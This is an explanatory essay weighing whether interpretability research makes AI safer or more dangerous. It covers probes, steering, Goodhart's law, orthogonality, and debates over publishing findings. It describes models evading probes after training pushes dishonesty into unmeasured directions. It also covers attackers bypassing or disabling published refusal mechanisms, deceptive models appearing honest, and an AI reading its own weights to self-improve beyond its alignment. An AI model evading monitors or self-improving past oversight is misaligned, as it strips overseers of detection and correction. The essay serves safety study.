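# How a deeper understanding of AI models' internals could make AI less safe

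## What it means to read a model's internals, and why orthogonality matters

Interpretability is research that explains what an AI model does by studying its internal workings, not only its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers, in a large language model) until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down the procedure the model ends up with, and in almost all cases nobody understands it, so interpretability researchers try to recover it afterwards. Many do this for safety, hoping that a developer who can see how a model reaches its answers can catch a dangerous tendency before it shows in behavior. But the same knowledge has other uses, some of which could make AI less safe.

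### Activations, features and circuits

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, the model's components compute new numbers from the old ones and add the results to the list. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The hard part of reading a model's internals is working out what the activations stand for, since anyone with full access to the model can easily record them.

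The obvious approach is to read a model one neuron at a time, a neuron being roughly one position in such a list, but this rarely works neatly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a single neuron often responds to several concepts that have no apparent connection. Its example of the neater case is a neuron that has a high value whenever the word "blue" appears and a value near zero otherwise. If forcing the value up or down also moves the output toward or away from blue things, the neuron more or less stands for blue.

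Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons at once. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for a concept. Three activations mark a point in three-dimensional space, and several thousand mark a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Moving the point in a feature's direction means more of the concept. Barez and colleagues say a feature must predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature must change the behavior that goes with the concept. They also caution that a direction controlling whether a model refuses a request need not be the only place where the model represents refusal, which matters a good deal for safety.

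A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier. Other circuits work in much less familiar ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small model that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers worked out only in retrospect that the model used Fourier transforms, adding numbers by means of waves rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

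Sharkey and colleagues see such cases as a reason to reverse engineer a network, which means splitting it into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guesses. The alternative is to start with a human concept, such as dishonesty, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. That usually takes much less effort, but researchers can only find what they thought to look for.

### A probe worked by hand

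The standard tool for finding a concept chosen in advance is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as dishonesty or toxicity. To build one, researchers collect labeled texts, run them through the model and record the activations at some layer, often near the middle. They fit a weight for each activation, plus a constant called the bias, so that the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

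Using the finished probe takes one line of arithmetic. Take a toy model with three activations, which for some input have the values 2, −1 and 3, and a dishonesty probe with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1:

$$0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts any score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1. It converts a score of 0.5 to about 0.62, which one can take as a 62% chance that the property is present. The developer also picks the threshold for raising an alarm, so this input would trigger one with a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.8.

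Probes in real products compute the same sum with far longer lists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs, the simplest of which averages the score over every token of a prompt. This work at Google DeepMind contributed to probes that now monitor Gemini, the company's main language model, for misuse. Probes are appealing largely because they add almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

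A reading of 0.62 is evidence that the activations contain information about dishonesty, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may have picked up something that accompanied dishonesty in the labeled texts. One way to test this is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. In the toy model, the deletion leaves (1.5, −2, 2.5), which makes the weighted sum exactly zero. Only the bias remains, so the reading falls to about 0.27. If the model's behavior also changes, the information contributed to that behavior. If the behavior stays the same, the result is ambiguous, since the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

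### Reading, steering and training

Deleting a direction goes beyond reading, which leaves the computation unchanged, whether it is used for live monitoring or to audit a released model. Steering also intervenes, by changing the activations while the model runs. Adding the probe's own weights to the toy activations gives (2.5, 0, 3.5) and raises the reading from 0.62 to 0.88. If the direction controls dishonesty, the model should now behave more dishonestly, and subtracting the weights should have the opposite effect. Researchers often get a steering direction instead by averaging the activations over examples of a behavior they want and subtracting the average over examples of one they don't. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect stops when they stop adding the direction.

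Using internals in training has more permanent effects, because training changes the model's parameters. The method in *VSPO* (2026), for example, steers a model during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the trait more lasting. A developer could also take a cruder approach and penalize the model whenever a probe flags dishonesty.

The toy model shows why that is delicate. The probe reduces three numbers to one, so many different activations produce the same reading; (4, −1, 1) also gives 0.62. Training that pushes the reading down might make the model more honest, or it might move the traces of dishonesty into a direction the probe does not measure.

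### The orthogonality thesis

How much any of this matters depends partly on whether a system's goals improve as it becomes more capable. The best-known negative answer is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so you can move along either without moving along the other. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake.

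Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This skill would be as useful to an agent that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach as to one that wanted to cure disease. The "almost" allows for a few odd cases. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

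Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can hold even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because an agent could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty the full grasp requires. This answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and feel moved to do it. The answer depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, which seems right for this purpose because the ability to plan and carry out plans is what would make a system with bad goals dangerous.

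The orthogonality thesis is about which pairings of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not imply that real training runs are equally likely to produce every pairing.

The orthogonality thesis plays a fairly modest role in the debate over interpretability. Suppose that a study of a model's circuits shows why the model loses track of long plans, and the developer fixes the fault. If capability and goals vary independently, the fix improves the model's planning but not its goals, and a model whose goals were slightly wrong will pursue them more competently. The thesis means that we can't assume goals will improve by themselves, but it gives no reason to think that understanding a model makes its goals worse.

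*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a defense of the orthogonality thesis, points out that language models have become much more capable in three years but still flatter their users and make things up. This is evidence against the idea that capability automatically brings good conduct, but it does not show that the two are independent.

Someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis would worry less about gains in capability, because they would expect better goals to come with greater intelligence. Heylighen (2026) takes a similar position on language models in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that they absorb values along with knowledge from human text, and that their goals come from users' prompts and not from any drive of their own. He also argues that an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed by possibilities it had no way to sort.

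Part of this is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Training on human text could tie goals to capability in today's models even if the two could vary independently in other kinds of mind. How reassuring this is would then depend on how strong the tie is and how well it holds as developers add other kinds of training.

### Goodhart's law and the held-out check

A probe's reading is a stand-in for something the developer cares about and cannot observe directly. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once it is made a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In Heylighen's example, when a school judges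 teachers by exam results, they work on the results and students' understanding suffers.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind the law, and an examination will do to illustrate them all:

- The highest scorers are partly the luckiest, so selecting on the score also selects for luck.
- A link between score and knowledge that holds for ordinary pupils may break at the extremes.
- Somebody can change the score without touching what it measures, as when a teacher alters the grades.
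- People with aims of their own can game the test.

In training, the corresponding force is optimization pressure, the push toward whatever raises the score being trained on.

The effects of Goodhart's law vary in severity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a measure as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy, and examines how the goal changes as the measure rises. In the benign case, the goal keeps rising, although the measure becomes less and less useful for telling which of the top scores is really better. In the weak case, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

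The outcome depends heavily on how large the discrepancy can get. When the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign case. When very large discrepancies are not especially rare, extreme scores consist mostly of discrepancy, and one of their examples ends in the strong case. A developer who trains against a probe would therefore want to know how far training can push the probe's reading from the truth, but this is hard to know in advance.

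A version of this problem is common in machine learning. A model can fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. This is called overfitting, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats it as an instance of the law. The usual safeguard is to keep some examples out of training. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, use separate prompts to train their probes, set the thresholds and run the final test. A held-out check applies the same idea to a whole model. Because the check played no part in the model's training, it keeps its value as evidence.

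*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the researcher discussion site Alignment Forum, gives a numerical example. Suppose that only one in ten of a developer's training methods produces an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, as do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer runs the test only after training and discards the models that fail, half of the remaining models are aligned.

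Now suppose that the developer penalizes failure during training instead, and that a slight change can make a failing misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Almost every model then passes, and the proportion of aligned models stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the setup by Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a judgment about what training would probably do. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence into French will find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract somebody who uses a chatbot.

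Keeping a weak test out of training does not make it reliable. If only one model in a hundred is aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Retraining until a model passes also favors models that pass without being aligned, though much less than training directly on the test does. A reply on the same site, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a sharp distinction between measures used in training and measures held back for testing, since ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment. On that view, a developer always trains on some measures and reserves others, and has to choose which.

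### Four routes from understanding to harm

With these ideas in place, the ways in which interpretability could backfire are fairly easy to state:

- In capability spillover, researchers discover how a mechanism works, developers use the discovery to design or train stronger models, and the models gain abilities without any matching improvement in their goals.
- In false assurance, researchers explain part of a model, its developer takes the part for the whole and releases the model or relaxes other safeguards, and the harm comes from what nobody examined.
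- When developers train a model to satisfy the tools that read it, optimization pressure can produce a good reading while the bad behavior survives, and the developer loses the instrument that would have revealed it.
- When researchers publish the mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, attackers can write inputs that fail to trigger it or, in an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change), disable it.

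Spillover into capabilities can be deliberate. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and better use of what models have learned among the field's goals, alongside monitoring for dangerous behavior. Spillover is also the danger that depends most on the orthogonality thesis, because if goals reliably improved with capability, more capable models would be safer. The danger from attackers doesn't depend on the thesis, because the bad goals are the attacker's.

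## The view that understanding protects more than it endangers

Many interpretability researchers accept that their work could make AI less safe, but still want more of it, done openly. They think ignorance of how models work is the greater danger, because they expect companies to build powerful models whether or not anyone understands them.

### Opacity as the source of the danger

The best-known statement of this view is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but that people can still influence the order in which things get built. He wants to understand the models before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

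Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI arise because developers can't see why a model does what it does. They can't reliably predict when it will deceive people, and they struggle to rule deception out. Watching the model's behavior is of limited help, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Misuse is also hard to prevent, because developers discover jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) only by trial and error. Someone who could see inside the model might block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

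Amodei proposes something like an MRI scan for models, a checkup that would probably catch tendencies to lie or seek power. A developer would scan a model, try to fix any problems found, and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Amodei would be very hesitant to train production models on the scan's results, so that the scan remains a test the models were not trained to pass.

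Powerful AI may arrive before interpretability is ready. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wants many more people to work on interpretability. He also wants export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to catch up on interpretability. If interpretability takes ten years, that lead would be far too short. Amodei responds that partial progress still helps, since each advance lets developers diagnose more problems. Anthropic also set itself a faster target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

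How much of the danger comes from opacity is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field but concedes that interpretability played no publicly known part in solving this problem. People noticed the flattery in the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safeguards, said in a 2026 interview with podcast host Liron Shapira that by the end of 2023 researchers had understood such failures well enough to prevent this one.

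Neither example weakens Amodei's argument about deception much, because GPT-4o was not hiding anything. Potts himself expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. But the examples suggest that developers could avoid a good deal of harm without understanding models any better than they do now.

Amodei does not weigh the possibility that interpretability will speed up progress in AI capabilities. He says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest in interpretability too. Other researchers have defended the field against the worry that it will advance capabilities.

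### Three researchers on spillover, then and now

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked several safety researchers about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a model's circuits. Their post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, also gives a basic case for publishing. Alignment probably needs many people combining partial approaches, which is hard when the work circulates privately. Researchers who expect to publish also check their findings more carefully and get more criticism.

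Richard Ngo, one of the researchers they asked in 2023, wanted to publish almost everything. He put spillover "so far down the list of things we should be worrying about" that he suspected objectors of following a moral rule instead of weighing likely effects. He acknowledged spillover more openly in *Defining alignment research* (2024), which argues that it is very difficult to classify research by its effects, and that interpretability will let people both inspect a model's thinking and extract more capable behavior from it, for example by steering. But his support for the field has not weakened. He still favored research into how models think over research that only studies their behavior, and more recently he has called mechanistic interpretability one of roughly two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him.

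Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave Hobbhahn and Chan a more qualified answer. He worried about results that would directly help someone build stronger models. But he thought that tracing indirect effects, such as somebody later building on a basic insight, was too hard and too paralyzing to be worthwhile. He wanted a large field that included academics who were excited about capabilities, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for it. He thought that if publishing a piece of research would directly cause harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

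Nanda has since changed his mind about what interpretability can achieve. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), his team reports disappointment with attempts to reverse engineer whole networks, which they say still feels "far out of reach". He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods. He still supports openness, and the team's post calls on researchers in companies and universities to join them.

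In 2023 Nanda wanted to judge research by what it taught him about models, and he disliked the idea of a field whose goal was "to make a number go up". His team at Google DeepMind now wants researchers to measure progress on concrete tasks, mostly safety tasks such as uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Still, I expect people to find more uses of every kind for tools selected for practical usefulness, including uses that improve capabilities.

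In Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, Casper argued that many methods that make a network easier to interpret, such as dividing it into modules or forcing information through a bottleneck, also make it worse at its task. A developer interested only in performance would have little reason to copy them. He allowed for exceptions, including tools for editing models. Around the same time, in comments posted as scasper, he wrote that the risks of interpretability were most likely lower than those of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers.

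The observation about performance has held up reasonably well. Google DeepMind reports some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. But the observation mainly concerns methods that change a model to make it easier to read. Mechanistic interpretability usually studies an ordinary model as it is, and what researchers learn from it could help someone design a better model without losing performance.

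Casper has since become much more critical of alignment research in general. He told Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he worries more about the companies and countries that would control them. This objection doesn't affect his earlier point that interpretable models are less capable.

### What secrecy would cost

Even people who want to keep some findings private accept that this would slow research. For example, Nate Soares acknowledges in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that sharing insights less widely has "real research costs". How much research would slow depends on what kind of work interpretability is.

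A writer who goes by 1a3orn, quoted in the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, argues that people underestimate how much is lost by keeping interpretability research private because they imagine the field as a theory that awaits one big insight. A small, trusted group might find such an insight in private. But interpretability also produces tools, and tools get better because many people use them, complain about them and make small changes. Early cars improved this way, as did PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. A private interpretability tool would miss most of these improvements.

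1a3orn accepts that open tools would probably advance capabilities, but would still prefer having them to slower progress without them. In the scenario 1a3orn would accept, capabilities after five years are six months further along than they would have been without the tools, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so to improve them. This judgment depends heavily on what people would be trying to improve. If most of them wanted better performance, the tools might advance capabilities by more than six months and do little for safety.

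There is some evidence that interpretability is a craft. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares its aims to understanding, editing and debugging software, though it has a commercial interest in that comparison. Google DeepMind's experience is more informative. Nanda's team there spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into large numbers of features, and mostly measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activations. The team now thinks it learned far more by trying the tools on actual problems. In one case at Anthropic, a steering direction made from a single pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders at stopping a model from changing its behavior in response to signs that it was being tested.

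This supports trying tools in practice, but it is weaker evidence for publishing them, because both companies did much of this work internally, on their own models. A large developer can get thousands of hours of use out of a private tool. Secrecy would do more harm to academics and independent researchers, who need tools built by others and may notice problems that a company's staff miss.

### Capability research goes on anyway

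The counterfactual argument is that withholding interpretability research would do little to slow capabilities, because so many people are already working on them. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post thinks this makes publication an easy choice, since a useful finding greatly speeds up the small field of interpretability but barely affects the much larger effort to build stronger models.

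Suppose interpretability research makes 10 units of progress a year and capabilities research makes 1,000. A finding that adds one unit to each speeds up interpretability by 10% and capabilities by 0.1% that year. To speed up both by the same percentage, the finding would have to add 100 times as many units to capabilities as to interpretability. Comparing percentages makes sense if, as Amodei believes, what matters is how well people understand models by the time those models become very powerful.

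The size of the advantage depends on who counts as a capability researcher. Ngo calls some estimates of their number "very misleading", because most machine learning research improves performance on narrow applications and is unlikely to make AI more capable in general. If the relevant capability research makes 100 units of progress a year instead of 1,000, the finding needs to be worth only 10 times as much to capability researchers for the two effects to balance.

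A more serious problem is that the average finding may not matter much. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad, so five harmless publications are weak evidence of what a major one would do. Their example is superposition, in which models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A breakthrough there could greatly improve interpretability, but it might also reduce the computing power language models need by a factor of ten. The counterfactual argument is persuasive for routine work, but much less so for a discovery like that.

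An academic at the University of Melbourne argues in the same discussion that university researchers will publish something in any case. If they moved from ordinary machine learning to interpretability, they would probably favor topics useful for both safety and capabilities, but even that would be an improvement on their current work.

Others in the discussion doubted that interpretability is any safer than the research it would replace. One commenter said that anyone trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible should want to hire Chris Olah, a founder of the field. Another replied that improving training is hard even for the many people trying to do it, so researchers with other aims are unlikely to do it by accident. They discussed betting on whether machine learning engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability writing among the ten most useful things to read. A survey could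 settle that bet, but it would not settle whether interpretability is safer than other AI research.

### What would change if interpretability worked

Interpretability research appears to have contributed little to capabilities so far, but several of its defenders say this is because it has not worked very well. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that the field had had little effect on either capabilities or alignment, mostly because "we aren't very good at it", and that real success would probably help both. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect its usefulness for capabilities and for alignment to grow roughly in proportion. Even the claim that it has contributed little to capabilities is disputable, since Potts defends interpretability partly on the grounds that it has already improved models.

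Lucius Bushnaq, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection, thinks that to detect deception reliably, researchers probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performs about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He expects that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because developers found today's designs largely by guesswork.

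The protection Amodei hopes for requires interpretability to become far better than it is, so a defender of openness can't assume that spillover would stay as small as it has been. They can still argue, as Nanda did in 2023, that the benefits of success would outweigh the larger spillover.

Casper's observation might also not hold. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine that a better understanding of superposition leads to models that are both cheaper to run and easier to interpret. They think this might be better than gaining the same capabilities through scaling and trial and error. But they expect developers to then modify the new designs by trial and error, which would gradually make the models harder to understand again.

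The argument against secrecy also weakens if interpretability tools become powerful enough. One participant in the discussion asked whether researchers should publish a tool that could explain every part of a network in plain terms. The commenter who had argued most firmly for publication said the answer was unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is faster progress in interpretability, and such a tool would have mostly finished that work.

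Amodei's central claim, that it is dangerous to rely on powerful systems nobody understands, would still hold. If anything, a working scan would make it harder to excuse a developer who didn't use one. But a scan protects people only from models whose developers use it and act on the results, while a discovery that makes models more capable can help every developer. Casper gave Shapira an example of this imbalance. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator with strong safeguards against fake pornography. Four months later Stable Diffusion was released openly, with similar abilities but without comparable safeguards, and DALL-E 2's safeguards did very little to stop the spread of such images.

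## The view that the most powerful findings should stay private

Some researchers want much more interpretability research but would keep its most powerful results private. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, argued for this in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He considers interpretability some of the best safety research that many people can pursue in small steps, but he finds it entirely plausible that a better understanding of AI systems will help capability researchers a lot.

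### Grow in the open, then close

The argument has four steps:

- In 2023 the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, so publishing did little harm.
- The field needed to grow, and secrecy would have held it back.
- If interpretability ever gets good enough to change humanity's prospects, researchers will come across serious capability improvements before they know enough to make AI safe.
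- They therefore need to start working in private before they reach that point.

Soares offers this as a guess and leaves the weighing of costs and benefits to the researchers. He thinks it is much more important to keep direct capability research private. His main aim was to make it acceptable to say there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private.

The third step is the crucial one, and Soares says little to defend it. Lucius Bushnaq offers some support for it in his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's collection. He thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities largely because it has been so bad, having "barely figured out the first thing" about the insides of networks. He also sees little sign that today's designs are anywhere near the best that existing hardware and data allow. If he is right, people who really understood a model could probably improve on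 it a great deal, and the harmlessness of past publications is little evidence of what they would find.

This is a fair point about the evidence, but it makes the claim hard to test, because one can always say that a harmless finding wasn't deep enough. Useful safety tools may also arrive before the dangerous insights do. A developer can train a probe on labeled examples without understanding any circuits, and Google already uses probes to monitor Gemini for misuse. If probes could also detect deception reliably, researchers would get much of the safety benefit first. Bushnaq doubts this, because he thinks detecting deception takes a far deeper understanding.

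Even if Soares is right about the order, researchers would have to recognize when to start keeping their findings private. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which Soares also wrote, illustrates the difficulty with two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and nobody would need to hide a safety insight of that kind. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight basic research would produce.

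The time to stop publishing could also come sooner for economic reasons. One commenter under Soares's 2023 post had thought that most advances came from trying design changes and keeping whatever worked. This costs more as models grow, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas instead.

### Who would use a general finding

Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most people in machine learning care more about capabilities than about alignment, so a widely read paper will mostly reach people who want to build stronger models. A commenter under their post added that improving a network seems easier than understanding it. The commenter admired Anthropic's work on circuits but thought publishing it had probably been harmful.

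The counterfactual argument for publishing relies on the same imbalance, but its conclusion is that one more finding will hardly affect a field as large as capabilities. This holds if the finding adds about as much progress to one field as to the other. In the earlier example, interpretability research makes 10 units of progress a year and capabilities research makes 1,000. If the number of uses people find for a result is proportional to the number of people looking, a finding that adds 1 unit to interpretability will add 100 to capabilities, and both fields will speed up by 10%. If uses in capabilities are also easier to find, capabilities will speed up by more than 10%.

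Incentives may make this worse. In *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety* (2023), Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that most mechanistic interpretability will advance capabilities rather than oversight, because institutions have little reason to turn down capability gains or submit to monitoring. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a writer who goes by plex compares the field to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak and needed much the same technology as nuclear missiles. Plex suspects that interpretability has come to dominate alignment research partly because it could help the large AI companies improve their models. But Amodei's argument about deception would also attract people to the field, so the field's growth is weak evidence for plex's explanation.

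All this applies much more to general findings than to specific ones. Few people building language models can use an account of how one small network does clock arithmetic. In a 2023 essay, *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, Nicholas Kross tries to separate more dangerous research from less dangerous research by asking whether it gives people more control over an AI. Kross counts research as dangerous if it makes powerful models easier to train, or if it helps people understand a model's thinking better without giving them a reliable way to change it. Kross considers research that helps people steer a model less dangerous.

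The rule about sharper pictures seems too strict. A scan that revealed deception would be valuable even if nobody could repair the model, because the developer could decide not to release the model. The rule about steering is probably too lenient because, as Ngo points out, developers can also steer a model toward more capable behavior.

### An AI that can read itself

A more dramatic worry is that an AI could use interpretability to improve itself. The fullest version of this argument is *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, published by RicG in May 2023. RicG imagines an AI that is better than humans in most domains and is allowed to study its own parameters. It works out which algorithms its network runs and rewrites some of them as ordinary code. Improving a network normally takes another expensive training run, but the AI can edit code directly, and each improvement makes it better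 at finding the next. Its developers aligned the original network, but RicG assumes that the AI's abilities will outgrow whatever alignment that training achieved. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so rewriting its planning algorithms wouldn't guarantee better ones.

RicG lists the assumptions and says the shakiest is that the extracted code would run efficiently enough on available hardware. Graphics chips are already very good at the matrix multiplications that make up a neural network. One commenter had a more basic objection, doubting that the knowledge in a large network can be compressed much further into an algorithm. On that view, the network is large because the problem is hard, and an AI that could read its own network would gain just one more route to self-improvement. Researchers can sometimes extract a neat algorithm from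 a network, as they did with the clock arithmetic model, but that model was doing addition, which has a neat algorithm. It's much less clear that there is one for writing a good essay.

Since 2023, AI self-improvement has come closer through ordinary research. In November, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a passage in which Anthropic expects that its model Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is a technique that gets more out of the same computing power. An AI can look for one by running experiments, as human researchers do, without examining its own parameters.

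RicG proposes that no company should let an AI look at its own weights, and that intelligent machines shouldn't automate interpretability, though narrow tools would be fine. This would close off one shortcut while leaving ordinary research open, but it could also hinder safety research. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI systems are likely to make useful progress on interpretability because computers can check some of the results automatically, which is harder in other kinds of alignment research. That progress may be limited to safety problems with well-specified objectives.

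A developer could compromise by having a separate, weaker AI read the stronger one's internals, but this only helps if the stronger AI can't access the methods. Hobbhahn and Chan note that future models may read published work about how they function and how people test them, and that no filter on their reading will be completely reliable. This is a reason to keep such work private even if every human reader is well-intentioned.

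### Three ways to limit the danger

Hobbhahn and Chan propose differential publishing, which means sharing a result with fewer people the more it could advance capabilities. A researcher with a possibly dangerous result would first send it privately to a few trusted people. Safer results could go on forums where many readers care about alignment, then on a public preprint server, and finally to a conference. They consider foundational insights the riskiest to publish, because these can change how people design or train models. They see less risk in detection methods such as probes, and very little in a description of one more circuit. They advise caution by default because nobody can unpublish a result, but they tell newcomers not to worry much about a first project.

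This ordering is sensible, but it relies on researchers to judge their own discoveries when their careers often depend on publishing. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest asking someone more senior, who may have better judgment but can't foresee any better what a basic insight will lead to. Barez and colleagues would withhold less. They want researchers to hold back detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior where the potential harm warrants it, but they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself.

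Soares wants a network of people from many organizations who pledge not to use what they learn to advance capabilities and who share everything freely with one another. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he had "magic coordination powers", the whole field would work this way until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. A network would avoid some of the drawbacks of secrecy, since its members could still build on each other's work. Bushnaq would start setting up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, even if they relied only on people keeping their word, because doing it later would take up time when the least was left.

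The third approach is to choose safer questions. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, McKernon and Shovelain recommend studying a model's values rather than its plans, because developers can use what they learn about planning to make the model plan better. They also think it is much safer to make models understandable to humans than to other AIs.

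It may be hard to study a model's values separately from its capabilities. Kross discusses a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth to find the part of a model that searches for ways to reach a goal, and then replace the goal. If models have such a part, researchers would have to locate the search process to find what it aims at, and knowing how that process works would be very useful to capability researchers. Research on values would be safer if a model stored its values where researchers could read them without understanding the search.

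### An example with invented numbers

The choice between publishing a finding and sharing it privately can be made by adding up how each option affects safety and capabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing advances safety by 4 months and capabilities by 3, while sharing the finding within a trusted group advances safety by 2 months and capabilities by 0.2. Suppose also that publishing might attract new researchers, whose work would advance safety by another 2 months.

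| | Safety (months) | Capabilities (months) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Share privately | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Publish and attract researchers | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If the new researchers are left out, sharing privately is better, even though it halves the benefit to safety. Counting them makes publishing much better, and it would be better as long as they added more than 0.8 months. This is why Soares wanted the field to stay open while it was small. New researchers matter most to a small field, and in 2023 he thought publishing still did little to advance capabilities.

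Subtracting one column from the other assumes that a month of capability progress does as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If capability progress does twice that much harm, publishing with the new researchers gives 6 − 6 = 0, while private sharing still gives 1.6. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is close and safety is far behind might well choose a weight like that.

The sum also leaves out the effects of waiting. A group that keeps a finding private can still publish it later, but publication is permanent, so waiting has some value when the effects of publishing are unclear. However, others may make the same discovery in the meantime, in which case secrecy achieves only a delay. RicG took down an early version of the self-improvement argument after a reader warned that it might give developers a bad idea. Within about twelve days, OpenAI had announced that it was using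 GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, and RicG published an expanded version.

### Whether closure can be enforced

Conjecture wrote an internal policy for information that could speed up the arrival of advanced AI. The policy classifies projects as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, and the team and a coordinator must agree to each new member. Deliberate leaks lead to dismissal.

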